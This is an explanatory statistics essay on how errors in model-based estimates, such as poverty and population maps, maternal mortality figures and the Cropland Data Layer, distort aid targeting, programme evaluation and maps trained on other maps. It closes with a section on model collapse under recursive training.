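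Most makers of poverty maps have no pseudo-census. They compare their estimates with survey results for small areas and report R². But a survey result for a small area is itself a noisy estimate of the true rate. Suppose a survey interviews 16 households in each municipality. Where the true poverty rate is 40 percent, chance alone will typically move the survey result by about 12 percentage points. If true rates across the country have a standard deviation of 15 points, even a perfect map would reach an R² of only about 0.6 against the survey:

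15² / (15² + 12²) ≈ 0.6

Noise of this kind lowers a good map's score. R² calculated as a squared correlation does not account for bias, so a biased map can score higher than it should. Corral and his co-authors conclude that an analyst who relies on these scores can choose the wrong map.

Measured accuracy also depends on where the test places are. *High-Resolution Poverty Maps in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2020) reports an R² of about 0.9 for wealth estimates in countries such as Angola and Mali. To test maps for single countries, the researchers divided the surveyed places into four groups, trained on three and tested on the fourth, and repeated this until each group had been the test group. If such groups are formed at random, a test village often has a training village nearby. Neighbouring villages tend to be similarly rich or poor, so a model can score well by learning which districts are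 poor, but it can't do this in a province where no places were surveyed.

The ONS used a stricter test for its model trained in 2011, holding out whole regions, because neighbourhood boundaries had changed over the decade. For the models trained in 2021, it held out neighbourhoods at random. This difference in testing is another reason not to attribute the difference between 3.04 and 2.57 percent entirely to time.

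Ru, Tennant and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial heterogeneity in machine learning-based poverty mapping*, found that in unsurveyed parts of East Africa, the models overestimated welfare in poor regions, rural areas and places that depended on a single economic sector, and underestimated it in richer, more urban places with more varied economies. This resembles the shrinkage in the British model and is especially unhelpful for an aid agency looking for the poorest people.

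The researchers then tried methods that let the relationship between covariates and welfare vary from place to place. These methods raised overall accuracy but hardly improved it in the places where the earlier models had done badly. Someone comparing only overall scores would reasonably choose the newer method and might assume it had fixed the problem.

### Did the maps lose half the rural population?

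Even an independent measurement can produce a misleading test. Global population maps use the top-down approach, dividing census totals among small squares. Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025), in *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, checked five of these maps against records that don't depend on a census. National dam authorities report how many people are resettled before a new dam floods a valley.

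The researchers found usable figures for 307 reservoirs in 35 countries. They overlaid each reservoir's outline on a population map from five to nine years before the dam was completed and added up the people inside. Because the outlines were on average 19 percent smaller than the reported reservoir areas, they multiplied each sum by 1.23.

All five maps fell far short of the resettlement figures. WorldPop's map was 53 percent too low, and GHS-POP, from the European Commission's research centre, was 84 percent too low. Láng-Ritter and colleagues concluded that even the most accurate map underestimated the rural population by half, and they suggested that censuses might also be missing many rural people. One newspaper wrote that there could be billions more people on Earth than previously thought.

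In a reply published in December 2025, Uhl, Thomson and colleagues, who include makers of several such maps, point out that the maps treat lakes and reservoirs as if they had always been there. A map for 2000 may therefore show nobody on land that a reservoir flooded in 2008, although villagers still lived there in 2000. The census had counted those villagers, but the model placed them in nearby squares.

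If that is right, the missing people should reappear just outside the reservoirs. WorldPop's *Global population data experts refute claims of systematic rural underrepresentation* reports that they largely do, since most of the differences between the maps vanish when the comparison extends five kilometres beyond the shoreline. The map makers estimate that such misplacement affects 1.2 to 1.9 percent of the world's rural population.

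*Billions uncounted* (Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the claimed undercount, taken literally, would mean that between 1 and 2.6 billion rural people were missing in 2010. It adds that some residents leave long before a dam is finished. At Brombachsee in Germany, construction took almost 30 years, and the buyers acquired the settlements early on. At another German site only about 13 people remained, so an estimate of seven or eight produces a large percentage error.

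The timing problem does not fully explain the shortfall. Láng-Ritter and colleagues also tried population maps from 10 to 14 years before completion and got similar results for four of the five maps. The shortfall for the fifth, LandScan, shrank from 68 to 42 percent.

The sample is a bigger weakness. The 307 sites had about 3.6 million residents, 900,000 of them at a single site, and two-thirds of the sites are in China. When Láng-Ritter and colleagues left out China, the shortfall for the GRUMP map fell from 67 to 12 percent, while WorldPop's rose from 53 to 71 percent. WorldPop's overall shortfall had been smaller because its estimate for the largest Chinese reservoir was accurate. These changes undermine their advice on which map to use.

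The evidence doesn't support the claim that half of rural people are missing. Láng-Ritter and colleagues have since moved closer to their critics, writing in a later note on Aalto University's *"Significant proportion" of world's rural population missing from global estimates, says study* that people mapped in the wrong place may still have been counted, and that their study does not estimate the effect on the world total.

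But the map makers' figure of under 2 percent covers only misplacement around reservoirs. *Scaling and Population Loss in Mexican Urban Centres* (2025) compared GHS-POP with more detailed population data for metropolitan areas in Mexico. The map put too many people in the centres and too few on the outskirts and in outlying settlements, where its errors were also larger. Such errors don't change the national total, but they matter to anyone using the map to decide where to build a clinic.

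## How do errors in an estimate reach the decisions made from it?

The same error in an estimate can be harmless for one government use and serious for another. Much of the problem comes from shrinkage, seen earlier in the British population model and the East African poverty maps. Those models were not unusually bad, since any model that minimises its errors will produce shrinkage if its R² is below 1. The amount of shrinkage follows from a few lines of algebra.

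### Too few people at the extremes

Let y be a household's true welfare, ŷ the model's prediction and e the error:

y = ŷ + e

In a well-fitted model, e is unrelated to ŷ. If households with low predictions usually turned out to be poorer still, analysts could improve the model by lowering those predictions. The variances of unrelated quantities add up:

Var(y) = Var(ŷ) + Var(e)

The definition of R² then gives:

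Var(ŷ) = R² × Var(y)

At an R² of 0.5, the predictions have half the variance of the true values and 71 percent of their standard deviation. The missing variation is the part that the covariates don't explain.

Suppose that welfare and the model's errors are both normally distributed, and that the poverty line is one standard deviation below average welfare. The true poverty rate is then 15.9 percent. The model's predictions have the correct average but a narrower spread, so the poverty line is 1.41 of their standard deviations below that average. The poverty rate computed from them is therefore 7.9 percent, about half the true rate.

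The size and direction of the error depend on where the line falls:

| Position of the poverty line | True poverty rate | Rate from predictions, R² = 0.5 | Rate from predictions, R² = 0.8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 2.3% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| One standard deviation below the mean | 15.9% | 7.9% | 13.2% |
| At the mean | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| One standard deviation above the mean | 84.1% | 92.1% | 86.8% |

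Where most people are poor, the poverty line lies above the mean and the model overstates poverty. It understates poverty where few people are poor. The proportional error is largest for extreme poverty, so a country could appear to have almost eliminated it.

Measured inequality falls too. Suppose the logarithm of consumption follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.6. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone consumes the same to 1 when one person consumes everything, is then 0.33. It falls to 0.24 when computed from predictions with an R² of 0.5.

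The poverty rate also doesn't show the model's mistakes about individual households. In the example with a true rate of 15.9 percent, 159 of every 1,000 households are poor. The model puts 79 below the line, but only 52 of those are poor. A programme that paid every household with a prediction below the line would pay 27 that are not poor and miss 107 that are. Analysts can correct the poverty rate by adding random errors to the predictions to restore the missing spread, but this doesn't identify which households are poor.

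Statisticians can easily overlook shrinkage, because whether they find it depends on how they group the results. Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, derive this for ordinary linear regression. Among households with a given true value, the average prediction is:

average ŷ = mean + R² × (y − mean)

At an R² of 0.5, households that are truly two standard deviations below the mean are predicted, on average, to be only one below it. Yet households predicted to be one standard deviation below the mean are, on average, truly one below it. A check that groups households by their predictions will therefore find no bias, even though the model makes the poorest look much better off than they are.

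In *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025) tested their satellite model on African survey data that they had kept out of training. The model overestimated wealth in poor places and underestimated it in rich ones.

### Aid for the wrong places

Many aid programmes have a fixed budget and choose the poorest fifth of places rather than every place below a poverty line. If a model shrinks every prediction towards the average by the same proportion, the order of the places stays the same, so shrinkage alone doesn't affect which ones are chosen. But the model still can't distinguish places with similar covariates, which does change the order. With normal distributions and an R² of 0.5, the fifth of places with the lowest predictions contains only 57 percent of the true poorest fifth. At an R² of 0.7,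 it contains 68 percent.

Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, got similar results with real data from ten countries: Colombia, Honduras, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Peru, the Philippines and the United States. In each country they trained a model on three-quarters of the surveyed places and predicted average wealth in the rest (consumption in India and income in the United States). They repeated this 100 times with different random splits. R² ranged from 0.47 to 0.70.

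A simulated aid programme selected the fifth of places with the lowest predictions. It included between 54 and 71 percent of the true poorest fifth, depending on the country. Because the programme selects a fixed number of places, every place it wrongly includes displaces one that should have received aid.

Part of this modest success came from distinguishing cities from the countryside. Built-up areas are easy to recognise in a satellite image, and they are richer on average in all ten countries. Differences in wealth within a city, or between one village and another, are harder to detect. In every country, the model ranked places less accurately within urban areas, rural areas or both than across the whole country. When limited to rural places, the simulated programme found between 38 and 73 percent of the poorest fifth, and when limited to urban places, it found between 46 and 65 percent.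 An agency that runs a programme only in cities therefore can't rely on a map's national accuracy.

The errors also shifted simulated aid between urban and rural areas. In all ten countries, the model rated urban places as poorer than they were and rural places as richer, as expected from shrinkage. In eight countries, the rural share of the aid was 1 to 5 percentage points smaller than it would have been with the survey data. In the Philippines and the United States, it was 2 to 3 points larger.

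Aiken and colleagues attribute those two exceptions to a weaker link between wealth and urbanisation. A model that relies on buildings to identify wealth will tend to miss poor people in built-up areas. To test whether any inaccurate estimate would have the same effect, the researchers added random noise to the true wealth values until the errors were as large as the model's. In the Philippines and the United States, the noise moved aid away from rural areas, the opposite of what the satellite model did. Adjusting the averages could reduce the urban-rural bias in many countries, but it required reliable information on which places were urban and could worsen the bias in the two exceptions.

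A shift of a few percentage points between town and country is small compared with the 29 to 46 percent of selected places that did not belong in the poorest fifth. The results may also be too favourable for regions with no survey, because the researchers chose the test places at random.

Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, combined mobile-phone records with satellite data to rank 13,985 small administrative areas in Sri Lanka by poverty. Their model found 83 percent of the poorest quarter when they held out whole groups of neighbouring areas. When they held out one province at a time, it found 94 percent of the poorest quarter within Western Province but only 46 percent within Northern Province, where random selection would find 25 percent. The model also ranked rural areas more accurately than urban ones. All 1,925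 areas labelled as poor for training were rural, so it had no poor urban areas to learn from.

Even a model that matched those labels perfectly could misdirect aid, because the Sri Lankan team defined poverty by an index of housing and possessions from the 2012 census, while the official poverty figures concern consumption. The index identified only 17 of the 25 larger divisions that were poorest by the official figures. An aid agency that used the index to find areas of low consumption would miss the other eight even if the satellite model made no errors. The official figures are also small-area estimates based partly on the same census, so the comparison does not show which list is more accurate.

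Even a more accurate model leaves many decisions uncertain. In *Beyond Point Predictions*, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) trained one on satellite images and surveys of about 70,000 African neighbourhoods. It reached an R² of 0.75, near the top of the range in recent research. They measured wealth on a scale from 0 to 100 and calculated intervals that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. The median interval was 28.7 points wide. Centred on the average neighbourhood, an interval of that width runs from households with basic floors and few possessions to households with televisions and refrigerators.

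The researchers set a poverty line at 20 points and classified each neighbourhood by its prediction. The model put 20 percent of the truly poor neighbourhoods above the line and 13 percent of the others below it. These rates imply that about 35 percent of the neighbourhoods were poor and that the model classed about 37 percent as poor. The total was nearly right because the two kinds of mistake largely offset each other, unlike in the example with normal distributions. That is enough for a statistician who needs only the total, but aid allocated by these predictions would still have missed one poor neighbourhood in five.

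The researchers had to leave 31 percent of neighbourhoods unclassified to limit both kinds of mistake to 5 percent. They propose that agencies survey places where the estimates are uncertain before deciding on aid, and rely on the model elsewhere.

### Programmes that appear to work half as well

Researchers also use predictions as outcomes when they evaluate a programme. *A Scoping Review of Earth Observation and Machine Learning for Causal Inference* (Sakamoto, Jerzak and Daoud, 2024) lists this as one of five uses of satellite data in causal research. Predicting the wealth of every village in a trial is much cheaper than surveying them all.

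Suppose a charity draws half of a group of villages by lot and gives their residents cash, which raises welfare by 0.20 standard deviations. From the shrinkage formula, the prediction for each village is:

ŷ = constant + R² × y + noise

The evaluator subtracts the average prediction in the other villages from the average in those that got cash. The constant cancels out. If the noise is unrelated to the cash, it averages out too, and what remains is:

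effect on ŷ = R² × effect on y = 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10

Attenuation is the understatement of an effect that occurs when predictions stand in for true values. Pettersson and colleagues (2025) proved a general version, in which the estimated effect equals the true effect multiplied by the slope from regressing the predictions on the true values. For a well-fitted model, that slope is R².

A funder who looks at the predictions would conclude that each unit of improvement costs twice as much as it does, and might close a programme that was worth its cost. Adding villages to the trial doesn't correct this error, because it only makes the estimate of 0.10 more precise. The trial would also need twice as many villages to detect the effect, because the estimated effect falls by half while the standard deviation of the predictions falls only to 71 percent of the true one.

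The factor of R² applies only if the cash alters the predictions solely by altering welfare, and if a gain in welfare changes the covariates as much as an equal difference in welfare between two ordinary villages would. Lee and Chen's formal condition is that the variable under study must be unrelated to the part of the prediction that the true outcome does not explain. This condition often fails in practice.

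Reich (2026), in *Prediction decomposition for causal analysis*, explains how a very accurate model can miss an effect altogether. Reich separates stable differences between people from changes in each person's circumstances over time. In one simulated population, the stable differences have a standard deviation of 1,400 and the changes have a standard deviation of 600. If a model predicts the stable part perfectly and the changes not at all, its R² is:

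1,400² / (1,400² + 600²) = 0.84

A model that relies only on traits a programme doesn't change would estimate the programme's effect as zero. Phone records might show that a person lives in a wealthy area, for example, but a cash transfer won't change where they live. Reich reports that in a study of cash transfers in Togo, the actual outcomes showed an effect but the predicted ones did not. Reich suggests choosing models by how well they predict changes in the same people between two surveys, though it is a conjecture that a model that does this well will also detect a programme's effect.

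The error can also go the other way. If a charity gives families metal roofs and the model associates such roofs with wealth, predicted wealth will rise and the programme will appear to reduce poverty, even if the families consume no more than before.

A cheap measuring instrument may give the true value plus random error unrelated to both the true value and the programme. The programme's estimated effect is then correct on average, and a larger trial makes it more precise. Models that minimise their prediction errors usually don't behave like this, because they reduce those errors by shrinking their predictions towards the average.

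Bias can also disappear if the variable under study is among the model's inputs and the model has learned its effect correctly. Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Even Need Data?*, simulated an outcome that was the sum of ten independent factors and some noise, then estimated one factor's effect from predicted outcomes. With all ten factors as inputs, the estimate was close to the true value. When they left out only the factor under study, the predictions still fitted well, but the estimated effect was close to zero.

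Shrinkage also causes no bias when predicted welfare is the explanation rather than the outcome. Suppose a researcher wants to know how welfare affects school attendance:

attendance = a + b × y + other influences

Because y = ŷ + e, this is the same as:

attendance = a + b × ŷ + (b × e + other influences)

A regression on predicted welfare gives the correct b if everything in the brackets is unrelated to ŷ. This condition would fail if the model predicted welfare from distance to a town, and children far from town also missed school because of the journey.

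High accuracy is a poor guide to which of these cases applies. Salerno and colleagues used surnames to predict the race of Florida voters, then estimated each group's turnout in the 2008 election. For Black voters, the classification was 88 percent accurate and the turnout estimate was off by 0.1 percentage points. For a small group labelled "Other", the classification was 96 percent accurate, but the turnout estimate was off by 1.7 points. A model can score highly on a small group by placing almost everybody outside it, and surnames were little better than chance at identifying the people who belonged to "Other".

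### When income explains a figure made from income

Researchers can also mistake a model's assumptions for findings about the world, a problem called circularity. If a statistician predicts a country's maternal mortality from its national income, and an economist later regresses the published figure on national income, the regression will partly reproduce the statistician's equation.

Such an estimate can be simplified to a weighted average, like Fay and Herriot's, of the country's own data and the model's prediction. Suppose the model assumes that 10 percent more income goes with 4 percent fewer maternal deaths per birth, but the two are actually unrelated in a group of poorly recorded countries. If the countries' own data get a weight of 0.3, the economist will still find that 10 percent more income goes with about 2.8 percent fewer deaths, all of it from the model. If the countries have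 no data of their own, the economist will find the full 4 percent. The fit would also look excellent, because estimates computed entirely from the model's equation contain no measurement noise.

The UN's maternal mortality estimates are an example. Income per person is one of the three predictors in the latest report by UNFPA (2025) and its partner agencies. Until 2014, the estimated trends for countries with poor death registration depended on the predictors alone. The current model also uses a country's own data to estimate the trend where they exist, so relating the estimates to income is less circular than it was, but the problem remains where such data are scarce.

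Some of the inputs to estimates of maternal deaths also rely on model estimates. Sub-Saharan Africa contributed 1,063 country-years of data on maternal deaths, of which only 92 came from civil registration. Most of the rest came from surveys, which typically ask people about the deaths of their sisters. The UN agencies use these data to estimate what share of deaths among women of reproductive age are maternal, then combine that share with figures for total deaths and births. For 117 of the 237 countries in the UN's population estimates, the data on deaths were too sparse or poor to give complete death rates, so UN demographers used model life tables, which are standard patterns of mortality by age.

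The producers disclose enough for a careful user to see the problem. UNFPA and its partners describe the predictors and their sources. They also warn readers not to treat differences between editions of the report as trends, because the methods and data change, but that warning addresses a different mistake. The World Bank comes closer to warning about this problem when it notes, in a passage about how health tends to improve with income, that income per person is an input to the modelled maternal mortality figures. Anyone who plots those figures against income should therefore expect part of the slope to come from the model.

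The same caution applies to explanations of why maternal deaths have fallen. *Effect of maternity care improvement, fertility decline, and contraceptive use* (Ahmed, Ali and colleagues, 2026) examines the fall from 443,000 deaths in 2000 to 260,000 in 2023. UNICEF's *Maternal mortality declined by 40 per cent between 2000 and 2023* confirms that these are the UN's totals. According to the Gates Institute's *Family Planning and Maternity Care* (2026), the study found that better maternity care accounts for 61.2 percent of the decline and lower fertility for 38.8 percent.

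Fewer births mean fewer deaths at any given level of risk, so separating the number of births from the risk per birth is not circular in itself. Attributing a lower risk per birth to better care is harder to justify with these figures. Where data on deaths are scarce, the modelled risk automatically falls when more births have a skilled attendant, so the decline is not independent evidence that attendants saved those lives.

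Poverty maps have the same problem. The Sri Lankan model uses distance to roads as an input, so a researcher who used its map to study whether roads reduce poverty would recover some of the assumptions about roads already built into the model. A later model trained on such a map can pick up the same assumptions. Researchers need the list of a model's inputs before they use its estimates to test an explanation.

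### Intervals that are too narrow

Many analysts put predictions into standard statistical software as if they were measurements. The software then calculates uncertainty from the spread of the predictions and the number of places but leaves out the prediction error, so the results look more precise than they are.

Suppose a statistical office measures welfare in 200 randomly chosen villages, trains a model with an R² of 0.5 on them and predicts welfare in 10,000 others. Measure everything in standard deviations of true welfare, and suppose errors in different villages are unrelated. An analyst who treats the predictions as observations calculates the standard error of the average as:

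0.71 / √10,000 = 0.007

But the office learned the overall level of welfare from only 200 villages. The error e also has a standard deviation of 0.71, so the model's average could be off by about:

0.71 / √200 = 0.05

The proper 95 percent interval, which includes both sources of error, is about ±0.10, seven times as wide as the analyst's ±0.014. Predicting welfare in a million villages would narrow the analyst's interval to ±0.0014 but barely change the proper one. If neighbouring villages tend to have similar errors, the proper interval is even wider.

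False precision can occur even when the estimated effect is right. In one version of the ten-factor simulation by Salerno and colleagues, the model used only the factor of interest and one other. The estimated effect was close to the truth, but the interval was far too narrow. Besides the factor of interest, nine other factors and noise contribute equally to the variation in the true outcomes. Predictions from a perfect two-factor model would include only one of these ten sources of variation, so the analyst's interval would be about a third of its proper width.

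Errors in an estimate can still affect decisions when an error range is published, if users discard the range. The UN agencies estimated that countries affected by conflict had 504 maternal deaths per 100,000 births in 2023, with an uncertainty interval from 413 to 674. A researcher who enters only the 504 in a regression treats it as exact.

A programme evaluation can suffer from both false precision and attenuation. Suppose the charity's trial covers 10,000 villages, half of which get the cash. At an R² of 0.5, the estimated effect is 0.10, and the software reports a 95 percent interval from about 0.07 to 0.13. The true effect of 0.20 lies well outside that interval. Seeing a precise result from a large trial, the funder would have no reason to suspect that the programme worked twice as well as estimated.

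## What happens when estimates train the next model?

Researchers building a new map often have few or no measurements, while an existing map has a free estimate for every village or field. Many therefore use those estimates as labels, the answers the new model learns from. The new model then learns to reproduce the old map, including its mistakes, and the researchers often test it against that map too.

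### A map trained on a map

Suppose a welfare map has an R² of 0.6 against true welfare. A second team has newer satellite images but no survey, so it trains a model to predict the map's values from those images. In places held out from training, the model reproduces 95 percent of the map's variation, so the team reports an R² of 0.95.

Call true welfare y, the first map m₁ and the second map m₂. Each model leaves an error:

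y = m₁ + e₁

m₁ = m₂ + e₂

If both models fit their training data well, the shrinkage formula applies to each. The first map has 60 percent of the variance of true welfare, and the second has 95 percent of that:

0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57

If the first map's errors, e₁, are unrelated to the new inputs, the second map's R² against the truth is also 0.57. The team can't discover this from its own test, which compares m₂ with m₁ and doesn't use y. The test result would still be 0.95 if the first map were nearly worthless.

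The second map is almost as accurate as the first, so the copying itself has done little harm. The reported score is the bigger problem, because an agency that compared it with another map's score of 0.70 against a real survey would choose the worse map.

A second map can also be more accurate than the labels used to train it. Suppose the labels scatter randomly around the true values, and their squared correlation with the truth is 0.6. The new inputs explain 80 percent of the variation in true welfare and are unrelated to the noise in the labels. With enough training data, the noise averages out, and the second map reaches an R² of 0.80 against the truth. It scores only 0.48 against the noisy labels, so this time the test makes the map look much worse than it is.

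### When shrinkage compounds

Suppose another team copies the welfare map, a third team copies that copy, and so on, each with different inputs. If each copy keeps 95 percent of the variance of the one before, every team could report an R² of 0.95 against the map it copied. After ten copies, however, the R² against the truth would be 0.6 × 0.95¹⁰, or 0.36. In the earlier example with a true poverty rate of 15.9 percent, the original map would give a rate of 9.8 percent and the tenth copy 4.8 percent.

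Training a model on its own estimates doesn't always shrink them. If a model's predictions lie on a straight line, a new straight line fitted to them is the same line. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, show that this holds for any ordinary linear model that keeps the same inputs and has at least as many training examples as inputs. An office could refit such a model to its own predictions a hundred times without changing the estimates.

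A model refitted to its own estimates changes if modellers use regularisation, a penalty on large weights meant to stop the model from fitting noise. With one standardised input and a penalty of 0.1, each refit divides the weight by 1.1, so 39 percent of the original weight remains after ten refits.

Small samples have a similar effect. When a model has more inputs than training examples, the examples cannot determine all its weights, and each refit preserves only the part of the previous model that the new sample covers. Wu and her co-authors give a formula for the share of a pattern that survives. With twice as many inputs as examples, a pattern that varies no more than the rest of the data loses half its strength at every fit, so almost nothing remains after the first fit and ten refits. If the pattern has 25 times the variance of the rest, 65 percent of it remains after the same eleven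 fits.

Refitting also removes noise, often more noise than signal at first, so the error falls for a few rounds and then rises. On a poverty map, the contrast between city and countryside would probably outlast the differences between villages, which an aid agency in a rural district needs to see.

Predicted labels can do damage before anyone fits the final model, by distorting the choice of variables. In Kasaï-Oriental, Boo and colleagues chose their covariates partly by checking which ones correlated with their counts. In *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, Zhang and Chen (2026) study this kind of selection when a model's predictions replace the real values. In a dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 measures of gene activity, three selection methods moved away from the variables they had chosen with real labels over successive generations of predicted labels. Even a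 final model fitted to real labels then did worse, because it could not use variables that the methods had already discarded.

### The Cropland Data Layer

The Cropland Data Layer is the best-documented case of a map that trains other maps. The US Department of Agriculture publishes it every year for the 48 contiguous states and assigns each 30-metre square one of 254 classes, most of them crops. A classifier produces the map from satellite images, using farmers' reports to the government as ground truth. For land that isn't farmed, the layer relies on another satellite map, the National Land Cover Database.

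Crop researchers routinely treat the layer as ground truth. *From Time-series Generation, Model Selection to Transfer Learning* (2025) compares crop-mapping methods and takes its "trusted labels" for four American sites from the layer. The researchers kept maize and soybean pixels only where the layer showed a consistent crop pattern over eight years. This filter removes many one-off errors but keeps fields that the layer misclassifies the same way every year. The filter also removes fields with irregular histories, which are probably harder to classify, so scores on the remaining pixels may overstate how well every method performs.

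*Weakly Supervised Framework Considering Multi-temporal Information for Large-scale Cropland Mapping* (2024) warns that errors in labels from land-cover maps can make later cropland maps worse. In one part of Maine, though, the later map was better. In *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps*, Mughees, Montefoschi and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the layer to separate cultivated land from everything else. Its inputs were AlphaEarth embeddings, sets of 64 numbers that summarise a year of satellite observations for each 10-metre square.

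Two people then examined detailed aerial and satellite images of 385 random points in one block of southern Maine, without seeing the layer's labels. The new map matched the labels they agreed on at 95.3 percent of the points, and the layer matched them at 91.7 percent. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance. At 27 points, both people had independently chosen the same label, and it differed from the layer's.

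This fits the example with noisy labels. If the layer sometimes mislabels hayfields as forest and forests as hayfield, for no reason visible in the inputs, the classifier averages over the mistakes. It would reproduce a mistake that always occurs on the same kind of land. The result comes from one block and a simple two-way classification, and the two readers initially agreed on only 91.2 percent of the points. Mughees and colleagues do not claim that their method corrects the layer across Maine.

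Someone has to look at the land, or at least at better pictures of it, to tell whether a model has improved on the layer or copied it poorly. The model behind *CalCROP21* (2021), a dataset of crop labels for California, disagreed with the layer on 17 percent of 57.8 million pixels. All of those count as errors when the model is scored against the layer, but the researchers examined how green the disputed fields were through the season and judged their own labels generally more accurate. In one case, the layer labeled a field fallow, but a July image showed a crop growing on it. Their check was less strict than the blind reading in Maine, and other researchers can now train models on labels that are two steps away from the farmers' reports.

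### Did farmers plough up the prairie?

Errors that matter little in a map of one year can overwhelm a comparison of two years. For example, a region might have 500 crop fields and 500 grass fields, none of which ever changes. A map classifies 90 percent of each type correctly each year, and its errors in one year are independent of those in the other. It then shows 45 of the grass fields correctly in the first year but as crops in the second, and 45 of the crop fields as grass in the first year but correctly in the second. These 90 fields appear to have changed from grass to crops, and another 90 appear to have changed from crops to grass.

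The false changes cancel in the total only if accuracy stays the same. If the second map correctly classifies 95 percent of the crop fields instead of 90, the number of fields classified as crops rises from 500 to 525, and farming appears to have expanded by 5 percent.

American researchers have argued over this problem for more than a decade because the answer affects biofuel policy. Ethanol production in the United States rose from 6 billion litres in 2000 to 54 billion in 2014, and several studies used the Cropland Data Layer to examine whether farmers had ploughed up grassland to grow maize for ethanol. A 2015 study led by the geographer Tyler Lark estimated that cropland had grown by 1.28 million hectares between 2008 and 2012, while Department of Agriculture figures showed an increase of only 0.38 million.

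In *Measured extent of agricultural expansion depends on analysis technique*, Dunn, Merz and colleagues (2017) tested the layer in 20 counties of the Dakotas and Minnesota. The layer showed more than 540,000 hectares, over 12 percent of the land, changing from grassland to farmland between 2006 and 2014. Analysts who compared aerial photographs of the same counties found only a fraction of that change. In most counties, the layer's potential error was larger than the change it showed.

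Lark's team had already filtered the layer to remove false changes, and when Dunn and colleagues applied similar filters, the estimates dropped sharply. But in one North Dakota county, the filtered data still showed grassland turning into farmland on fields that had been farmed throughout. The layer also missed real changes, including 42 hectares of cleared trees.

Some of the criticism came from interested parties. Pritsolas and Pearson critiqued three of the studies for the Renewable Fuels Association, an ethanol trade group, after the Environmental Protection Agency had considered them in a 2018 report to Congress. But the technical objection doesn't depend on who paid for the critique. *Does the U.S. Cropland Data Layer Provide an Accurate Benchmark* (2015) reports a check of 14,400 points in South Dakota against detailed images, which found less cropland expansion than the layer showed.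 The researchers suspected that the layer's accuracy differed between 2006 and 2012. Lark (2021), in *Accuracy, Bias, and Improvements in Mapping Crops and Cropland*, also acknowledged substantial uncertainty about the layer's performance.

The evidence supports using the layer to describe a single year much more than it supports using the difference between two raw layers to measure change. A model trained on those differences would be even less reliable, because many of its examples of "conversion" would be fields that are hard to classify, and it could score well by learning to find those fields.

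### Model collapse

Model collapse is the degradation of successive models trained on earlier models' output. It builds up over many copies, whereas shrinkage and inherited errors can occur in a single one. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) brought the idea to wide attention. It concerns generative models, which produce text, images or other new examples that resemble their training data. As these models fill the web with text, later models will be trained on it.

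The simplest version needs only a normal distribution, also called a Gaussian:

1. Draw 100 values from a normal distribution with a variance of 1.
2. Calculate their average and their variance, dividing the sum of squared deviations by 100.
3. Discard the values and draw 100 new ones from a normal distribution with that average and variance.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

The variance in step 2 is slightly too small on average, because the values lie closer to their own average than to the true one. For n values, its expected size is (n − 1)/n of the variance of the distribution they came from, which here is 99 percent. The expected variance after 100 generations is:

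0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

About 37 percent of the original variance remains. With 10,000 values per generation instead of 100, about 99 percent would remain.

Statisticians usually remove this bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, but that does not prevent collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the expected variance then stays constant, yet the variance in every run eventually falls to zero. The average stays constant because a few runs have very large variances for a while. A typical run with 100 values loses about 64 percent of its variance after 100 generations. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) similarly notes that developers in practice train a sequence of models only once, so an average over hypothetical runs can hide collapse.

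Rare cases disappear first. A group that makes up 1 percent of a population has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a random sample of 100. If it is absent, a model that copies the sample's proportions gives it a probability of zero, and later models trained only on that model's output cannot recover it. Suresh and colleagues found that the time it takes for a word to disappear from a model's output is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original data.

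Shumailov and colleagues also tried this with a small language model, OPT-125m, which they first trained on Wikipedia text. Each later generation learned from text the previous one had produced. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting real text. When later generations saw none of the original text, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. When they mixed in a random 10 percent of the original text at every generation, performance fell only slightly.

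### Keeping the measured data

The Gaussian example discards all its real data after the first generation. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares this with a process that keeps everything, so that each new model learns from the real data and all the synthetic data so far. For linear regression, it calculates the expected error exactly. The table gives this error as a multiple of the first model's error.

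| Generation | Each dataset replaces the last | Datasets accumulate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100.00 | 1.63 |

Each generation adds its noise at full strength when its data replace the earlier data. If the datasets accumulate instead, the tenth is only a tenth of the total, so its noise has a tenth of the weight and adds a hundredth as much to the squared error. The total squared error is then the first generation's error multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, a sum that never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

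Their experiments with language models and with models of molecules gave similar results. Images of faces were a partial exception, because accumulating data slowed the decline but did not stop it. The generated faces still differed from one another in major ways, but details such as glasses disappeared.

In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) worked out the Gaussian example with accumulating data. With 100 new values per generation and the correction for bias, the expected variance settles at about 98 percent of the original. They also tested a compromise where all the data remain available but each model trains on a fixed-size random sample. Errors grew more than with full accumulation, but they usually levelled off.

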